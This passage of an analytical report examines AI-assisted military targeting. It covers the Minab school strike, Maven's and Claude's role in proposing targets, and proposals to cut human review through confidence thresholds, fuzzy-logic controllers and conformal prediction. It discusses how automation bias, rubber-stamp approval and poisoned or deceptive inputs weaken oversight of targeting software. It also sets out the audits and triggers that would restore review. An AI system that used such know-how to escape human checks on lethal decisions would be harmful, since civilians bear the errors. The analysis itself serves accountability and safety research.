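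Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been almost complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

The UN mission published its findings in September. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Since the missile seems to have hit the building that the planners selected, the central problem is how that building was labeled, though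 the findings do not by themselves show that the planners knew it was a school.

### Whether to blame people or AI

Early accounts blamed people for the strike. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that human intelligence failures had caused it. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

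These accounts can all be true. People failed to update the record, software may have proposed the target from that record, and a person may then have approved it. A person's approval doesn't show that they examined the evidence.

The software's contribution is less clear. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) says US officials confirmed that AI had helped analysts process intelligence and identify possible targets in Iran. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS, as noted earlier, traced the first day's targets to a list Central Command had kept for years. The software may have selected and ranked entries from that list, but the published accounts don't establish this for Minab. Amnesty International USA reports that Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg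 he did not know whether or how the military had used Claude to select targets.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements could be correct if nobody had designed Maven to look for outdated entries. The officers who expected a warning would then have misunderstood what the system did. They would have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the target had passed a check, although the software would have given no warning for either a barracks or a school.

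At Minab, staff may have relied on Maven to detect a problem it did not check for. Most of the experiments on reviewers did not test this form of automation bias, because their participants usually saw a wrong answer and had to decide whether to accept it. Training people to question Maven's labels would not have helped much unless they also knew which checks Maven did not perform.

Crootof, writing before the Bloomberg investigation, argues that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets is to blame, whether or not it included AI. The database entry supports this view because it was already wrong years before the war. But with Maven, commanders could prepare a very large attack while spending less time on each target. They chose that pace and are responsible for it, but the software still affected how targets were checked.

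### Old records and accuracy scores

The planners of the Minab strike reportedly relied on a database entry that was about nine years out of date. Even a perfect accuracy score for Maven's image models would not have revealed that error, because the score covers only the images the models label.

A simple model separates the two sources of error. Let a be the chance that a label was right when someone last checked the site, q the chance that the site's use changes in any one year, and t the number of years since that check. If a changed site does not change back, the chance that the entry is still right is roughly

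a × (1 − q)ᵗ.

Take 1,000 sites with invented values of 99 per cent for a and 0.5 per cent for q.

| | Years since last check | Expected wrong entries in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels 99% accurate when checked** | 9 | 54 |
| **Labels 100% accurate when checked** | 9 | 44 |
| **Labels 99% accurate when checked** | 1 | 15 |

In this example, a perfect classifier would remove 10 of the 54 errors, while having checked every site within the past year would remove 39. The real rate of change is unknown and surely varies. Armies may abandon bases quickly during a war, and towns may build schools and clinics on the land.

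Testing the whole database would reveal the problem only if testers compared the entries with recent pictures, local maps or another source not derived from the database. The accuracy report should also give the date of the evidence behind each label, since the date staff last opened or copied a file does not show how old the evidence is.

Software could help with this. A model that compared the 2018 picture with the old entry might have detected the playground if it could recognise Iranian schools, but someone would still have had to send its warning to the target list. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

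Testers could measure how well such functions work by planting outdated entries among sound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 entries are outdated, and the software flags 200, including 40 of the outdated ones. It would have found 80 per cent of the errors, but only one flag in five would be correct. Analysts would need 100 hours to check the flags at half an hour each, and the other 10 outdated entries would remain among the 800 unflagged ones.

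## Proposals to let measured performance set the amount of review

If analysts check only the database entries that software flags, the number of errors left in the other entries depends on how well the software performs. Some officers and academics would extend this selective review to targeting in general, so that people spend less time on labels the software is likely to get right.

### The case for less review

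People also misidentify targets, as they did in Afghanistan, so a human check doesn't guarantee accuracy. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that the choice between people and autonomous weapons should depend on which does better in practice. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. To meet it, the state would need to know the human error rate for the same task, which armed forces seldom publish.

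In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, management professor Michael Santoro argues more broadly that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people are tired, rushed and short of information. For example, soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van might then see one. If cues such as the van's movements are regular enough to guide a person, engineers could build them into a model; otherwise, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress. Santoro wants senior officials to decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

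Delay can also lead to deaths. If 1,000 detections arrive at once and ten analysts spend a minute on each, the last review ends 100 minutes later, by which time a mobile launcher may have fired and left. Time spent confirming obvious tanks also leaves analysts less time for doubtful trucks. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he recalls that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts.

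Human attention may also be more useful earlier in the process. In a news release, the American research organisation CNA (2018) criticises the widespread belief that human control of the trigger pull is a panacea. It describes a 2017 coalition strike on a bridge over the Euphrates that caused no direct civilian casualties but broke a pipeline supplying Raqqa with water. A last-minute check would have confirmed that the target was a bridge, but earlier analysis might have found the pipeline.

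Some defensive weapons already act with little review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators had switched on that mode. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* adds the Phalanx gun, which defends ships, and the fully autonomous mode of Israel's Iron Dome. Deveraux's US Army War College monograph, *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), calls rapid missile defence a generally accepted necessity. The precedent is narrow because a ship's crew may have only seconds to react and few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, whereas an operator targeting a truck may have time for a second look and must distinguish it from thousands of similar civilian trucks. Even in air defence, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

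### The case against

Many critics agree with Santoro that rushed review is weak, but they want to strengthen review. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. It adds that an enemy can exploit reliance on autonomy by poisoning training data or feeding the system deceptive inputs. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by the Arms Control Association, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that faster decisions can also spread mistakes faster.

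The disagreement depends largely on whether a reviewer can get information the software doesn't have. Santoro's objection concerns an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. It is much weaker against a reviewer who has time to open other footage or call a unit near the white van.

The Red Cross objects that software must not replace the judgments the law requires of people, and that objection holds even if the software is accurate on average. A force that had time for a check but skipped it because of a high score could also face the criticism Human Rights Watch made after the Minab strike, that it had failed to take all feasible precautions.

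The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that human review can be a safeguard but also a disadvantage against a faster opponent, and asks whether the people supposedly in the loop are doing anything. If they aren't, removing them would change little, but keeping them would give a false impression of safety.

### How selective deferral works

Selective deferral is the most common way to put the case for less review into practice. Engineers choose a confidence threshold. Labels that score at or above it skip full review, and the rest go to people. Two numbers describe the result:

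share skipping review = labels at or above the threshold / all labels

error rate among them = wrong labels at or above the threshold / labels at or above the threshold

Raising the confidence threshold never increases the share of labels that skip review. It usually lowers the error rate among those labels, but *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that this isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how confidence relates to error.

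The method can save a lot of work. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested software that outlines regions in images. Sending 10.9 per cent of pixels to review cut errors by 48.8 per cent, while choosing the same number at random would be expected to cut them by about 10.9 per cent. Both reductions depend on reviewers correcting the errors they receive.

The invented test and town show how selective deferral can go wrong. Suppose engineers set the threshold so that about 92 per cent of the classifier's "military" flags in the test skip full review. Suppose also that the scores for each kind of vehicle have the same distribution in the town as in the test.

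| | Flags in the test | Skip full review | Flags in the town | Skip full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military vehicles** | 8,730 | 8,100 | 485 | 450 |
| **Civilian trucks** | 135 | 60 | 1,350 | 600 |
| **Ambulances** | 60 | 40 | 300 | 200 |
| **All flags** | 8,925 | 8,200 | 2,135 | 1,250 |
| **Share wrong** | 2.2% | 1.2% | 77% | 64% |

The rule looks excellent in the test, where only 1.2 per cent of the flags that skip review are wrong. In the town, 200 of the 300 misread ambulances score above the threshold and skip full review, so even perfect reviewers could not catch them. The rule saves about 208 hours of review at ten minutes per flag. But even if reviewers caught 90 per cent of the wrong flags they saw, more than five times as many misidentified civilian vehicles would go uncaught as when the same reviewers checked every flag.

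### Choosing what to review by cost

A threshold can take account of harm as well as confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives a simple rule. Let q be the probability that a label is right, L the harm done by an error, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the label is still wrong afterwards. Review then reduces the expected loss if

q < 1 − r − c/L.

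Suppose a force weights a wrongful attack 1,000 times as heavily as a review. If reviewers leave 2 per cent of labels wrong, every label with a probability below 0.979 should go to them. If they leave 10 per cent wrong, the cut-off falls to 0.899. Poor reviewers therefore strengthen the case for less review, much as Santoro argues, but the force could also train them better or give them more time.

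The formula also assumes r is the same for every label. A label that is almost certainly right should stay right after review, unless the reviewer wrongly rejects it. The paper notes that reviewers differ in skill, that their errors may coincide with the software's, and that queues cause delay.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental software, takes into account that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a review carries a penalty of 1, wrongly labelling a civilian vehicle military carries 1,000, and wrongly labelling a military vehicle civilian carries 100. If reviewers make no mistakes, a "military" label should go to review when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 0.1 per cent, and a "civilian" label when that chance exceeds 1 per cent.

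If there is time for only one review, the reviewer should check the label with the larger expected saving. A "military" label with a 2 per cent chance of error has an expected loss of 20, while a "civilian" label with a 10 per cent chance has an expected loss of 10. The reviewer should therefore check the "military" label, even though the software gives it a higher confidence score.

These calculations need reliable probabilities. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that scores match real frequencies and that reviewers are always right, neither of which is safe to assume for targeting. It describes the second assumption as a deliberate simplification.

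### A proposal from the Army War College

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a military version of the idea. West Point hosts the undated paper, though its authors were at the Army War College. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day and worry that detections will pile up while analysts check each one.

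Their answer is a controller that decides how many steps a person must verify for each target. It has two inputs, the software's confidence in the detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A commander might choose a low setting in a city and a high one when friendly troops are about to be overrun. The controller then chooses one of three levels of human involvement:

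- **Maximum:** a person verifies the output of every step before the target moves on.
- **Moderate:** software runs the steps before final authorisation, but a person inspects its output if the classifier's confidence or the assessment of risk to friendly troops and civilians misses a strict threshold.
- **Minimum:** software runs everything except the final validation and authorisation.

A person always makes the final decision. To keep this step from becoming a new bottleneck, Lowrance and colleagues suggest that several officers, at any level of command responsible for the area, should be able to authorise strikes.

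The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories and so avoids sudden jumps at a cut-off. In the paper's example, a confidence of 66 out of 100 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate". Four of the nine rules then apply, each with a weight of one-quarter. The controller averages their outputs on a scale from 0 for minimum involvement to 1 for maximum. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

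The proposal sensibly makes the commander's risk tolerance explicit and asks analysts to spot-check images without cues from the software, which is the only way to find targets the software missed. But its main input is the software's confidence rather than its measured performance, so the overconfident Air Force program described earlier would have looked like a good candidate for minimum involvement. The commander's risk setting doesn't fix this, because it applies to the whole mission and is the same for an ambulance-shaped vehicle as for a tank.

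The officer giving final authorisation would catch such errors only if they looked at the evidence again and not just at the file. With minimum involvement, no one else would have checked the label.

Lowrance and colleagues had not tested the controller, but they suggested that a later version could learn how much review to require by receiving a penalty whenever people had to correct the result. This would work only if people noticed the errors. If they approved everything, the controller would learn to treat less review as always safe.

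Pfaff has since written more cautiously about basing trust on past results. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) says that this approach suits classifiers in principle, since people can compare a "tank" label with the sensor data, but is difficult in practice. For software that writes plans or predicts what an enemy will do, there is often no correct answer to check. A force that reduced review of Maven's image models because they had performed well would therefore have no basis for doing the same for the language models that summarise their detections.

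### When deferral widens the gaps

The misread ambulances in the town example reflect a known weakness of selective deferral. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, chosen because models rely on misleading cues in them, such as the background when telling water birds from land birds. As the models deferred more cases, average accuracy on the remaining ones rose in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often didn't benefit.

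In a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model deferred more cases, because it was most confident when it was wrong. In three other datasets, the worst group's results rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, deferring half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent, but raised the second-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent.

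Jones and colleagues also compared the results with a hypothetical system that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its deferrals fairly across groups. The worst-performing group would have done better under that system, so deferral was adding to that group's existing disadvantage.

If a classifier usually gets a group wrong, deferring its low-confidence cases can lower its accuracy on the rest of that group. Suppose its confidence on ambulances follows a bell curve, with 40 per cent of cases on the side of the correct label and 60 per cent on the wrong side. Deferral removes cases from the middle, where confidence is low, which leaves a larger share of the remaining cases on the wrong side. Deferring two-thirds of the ambulances would lower accuracy on the rest from 40 per cent to about 32 per cent.

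Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to the weakest group, can help. When Jones and colleagues first used it to bring the groups' accuracies close together, deferral then improved the results for every group. The method sometimes failed in the satellite image tests described earlier, but the finding suggests that it is useful for engineers to reduce the gaps between categories before anyone reduces review.

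A later paper, *Too Much of the Same*, found that deferral systems can send rare categories to people more often than common ones. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three methods deferred 38 to 48 per cent of collapsed-lung cases, compared with about 10 per cent of all images. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) likewise notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups. This is reassuring if the software tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. However, testers need to report the share of misread rare cases that reach a reviewer, which may differ from the share of all rare cases that do.

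Reviewers can also be affected when most of the cases they see have the same correct answer. The same researchers asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants recognised 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the pictures were smooth, but 62 per cent when nine in ten were. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the town, 850 of the 885 flags sent to reviewers would be on civilian vehicles. Reviewers would have to reject nearly all the flags, and some might approve a wrong one because so many rejections seemed implausible. Telling reviewers in advance what mix to expect might help.

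Small subgroups are harder to protect. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) observes that researchers usually check the fairness of deferral only across broad groups, and that deferral based on confidence affects small subgroups unequally. A force could balance the deferral rate for civilian vehicles as a whole and still overlook an unequal rate for water tankers.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

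Conformal prediction is a more formal way to decide which labels a person should check. The software returns a short list of possible labels instead of a single label, with a guarantee of how often the list will include the correct one.

Suppose engineers want the software to give each image a list of possible labels that includes the true one 95 per cent of the time. They set aside 999 labelled images that the model has not trained on and calculate a score for each, which is higher the worse the true label fits the model's output. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the new images come from the same population as the 999, the list will contain the true label at least 95 per cent of the time on average, whatever model the engineers use.

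A force could let a vehicle skip full review if its list contained only "military vehicle", and send it to a person if the list also contained "ambulance". But the guarantee covers all lists as a whole and may not hold for those with a single label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 lists contain a single label and 40 of those are wrong, while 10 of the other 600 omit the true label. The lists meet a 95 per cent guarantee overall, but 10 per cent of the single-label lists are wrong, and the vehicles that skip full review come from this group.

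The average can also hide poor accuracy for one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none under the age of 25.

Engineers can fix this for groups they name in advance. They divide the set-aside images into those groups and calculate a separate cut-off for each, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) explains. The software must be able to identify an image's group without the true label, so the groups could be districts or body shapes.

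A related method calculates a cut-off for each label, using only images of real ambulances to decide when "ambulance" stays on the list. It could guarantee that at least 99 per cent of ambulances will have that label on their lists and go to a reviewer. This requires at least 99 ambulance images. With fewer, the software could meet the guarantee only by putting "ambulance" on every list, which would send every vehicle to a reviewer. Even with 99 images, the guarantee holds only on average across the samples that engineers might have drawn. With an unlucky sample, the true failure rate could be about 3 per cent, the same limit that the rule of three gives for about 100 cases without an error.

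No method can extend a useful guarantee to every individual case without assumptions. Test data never contain every possible image, and the model could fail on a kind they lack. Engineers can rule this out only by making assumptions, such as that similar-looking vehicles have similar error rates. Barber and colleagues, who work with numerical predictions, recount earlier proofs that guaranteeing every case without such assumptions would require infinitely wide ranges. A classifier would similarly have to list almost every label, so people would have to review almost everything.

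Protecting every group above a certain size is nearly as hard. Suppose a force wants at most 5 per cent errors in any group that makes up at least 1 per cent of vehicles, without naming the groups. It could allow at most 0.05 per cent errors overall. Among 10,000 vehicles that means 5 errors, so a group of 100 would have an error rate of 5 per cent even if all the errors fell on it. Such a strict limit makes the ranges, or lists, very long, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. A force therefore has to name the groups it wants to protect.

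People can perform better for some groups than for others even when every group has the same guarantee. Cresswell and colleagues asked 600 participants to judge people's occupations from photographs or biographies, or their emotions from recordings. Some participants received conformal lists. The lists usually helped, but more for some groups than for others, and these differences were larger when every group had the same guarantee. The software had to offer longer lists for the harder groups to meet that guarantee, and long lists are less helpful. A reviewer gains little from the list "ambulance, army van or delivery van", but it would still be a useful reason to send the vehicle to a reviewer with better evidence.

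### What a sound argument for less review would need

A commander who wants to reduce review because a classifier performs well needs an upper limit on how often people or vehicles in each category are wrongly flagged and then skip review. For the town's 500 ambulances, a limit of 0.2 per cent would allow one such error. By the rule of three, testers would need 1,500 independent ambulance images with no errors to support that limit. An army could collect that many images of common trucks fairly easily, but probably not of people in wheelchairs or of an aid agency's few vehicles. It could still review every flag that might belong to a poorly tested category, but only if it could recognise those flags.

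The data also have to come from where the software will be used. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists five sources of error in deferral systems, including poor ranking, in which the software is more confident about its wrong answers than its right ones, and the move from testing to deployment. A navy that has watched the same strait for months can collect local images and check what the ships were. An army entering a new country can't do this in the first days, when the pressure to go faster is often greatest. It would be safer to start with full review and relax it as local results come in.

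Commanders would also need to know what the reviewers contribute. Testers could give the same planted images to the software alone, to people doing quick checks and to people doing full reviews. If quick checks caught 85 per cent of the errors and full reviews caught 90 per cent, the extra time might be better spent elsewhere. If quick checks caught only 20 per cent, replacing full reviews with them would be hard to defend. This condition is probably the easiest to meet in wartime, since testing requires only old images with known answers and some staff time.

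Random audits would show how often labels that skip review are wrong. If a force sent 5 per cent of the 1,250 skipped flags in the town for full review, reviewers would check about 62 of them in some ten hours and find about 40 errors, so the audit would expose the problem almost at once. Rare errors are harder to find. If only 10 of 1,000 skipped flags were wrong, a 5 per cent audit would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding even one. Auditing more of the flags near hospitals or on box-shaped vehicles would help. Like the people who label test data, auditors need evidence beyond the original image.

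Some categories should get full review no matter how well the classifier scores. Obvious candidates are red crosses, red crescents, and vehicles whose conformal lists include "ambulance". An enemy could paint a red cross on a launcher to exploit this rule, but a person would then look at the launcher more closely and it could still be attacked. The main drawback is that full review takes time, which ships and batteries under missile attack may not have, so they would have to apply such limits before switching to automatic mode.

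Finally, a force needs triggers that restore full review when conditions change. One trigger could be a poor audit result. Suppose commanders accept an error rate of 2 per cent and restore full review if 4 or more of 60 audited flags are wrong. This rule would restore full review needlessly in about 3 per cent of audits if the true error rate were 2 per cent, and would detect a true rate of 10 per cent in about 86 per cent of audits. Other triggers might be a new sensor, a software update, a change of season or a credible report of civilian harm. Lowering the threshold for flagging targets should also trigger full review, since officers reportedly lowered Lavender's when they ran short of targets.

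Deveraux proposes a similar safeguard for autonomous weapons, with formal investigations and a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. Such a database would help only if units reported errors promptly, and in war they may not learn for weeks what a missile hit. Triggers based on audits before a strike would work faster.

A trigger for restoring full review also requires enough reviewers to do the work. In the town, full review takes about 148 hours for the deferred flags and about 356 hours for all flags. If a force has reassigned some of its reviewers, it can restore full review only by bringing them back or by approving fewer targets until the remaining staff catch up. Commanders would have to agree to that slower pace before reducing review, because they would be under pressure to refuse it in the middle of a campaign.
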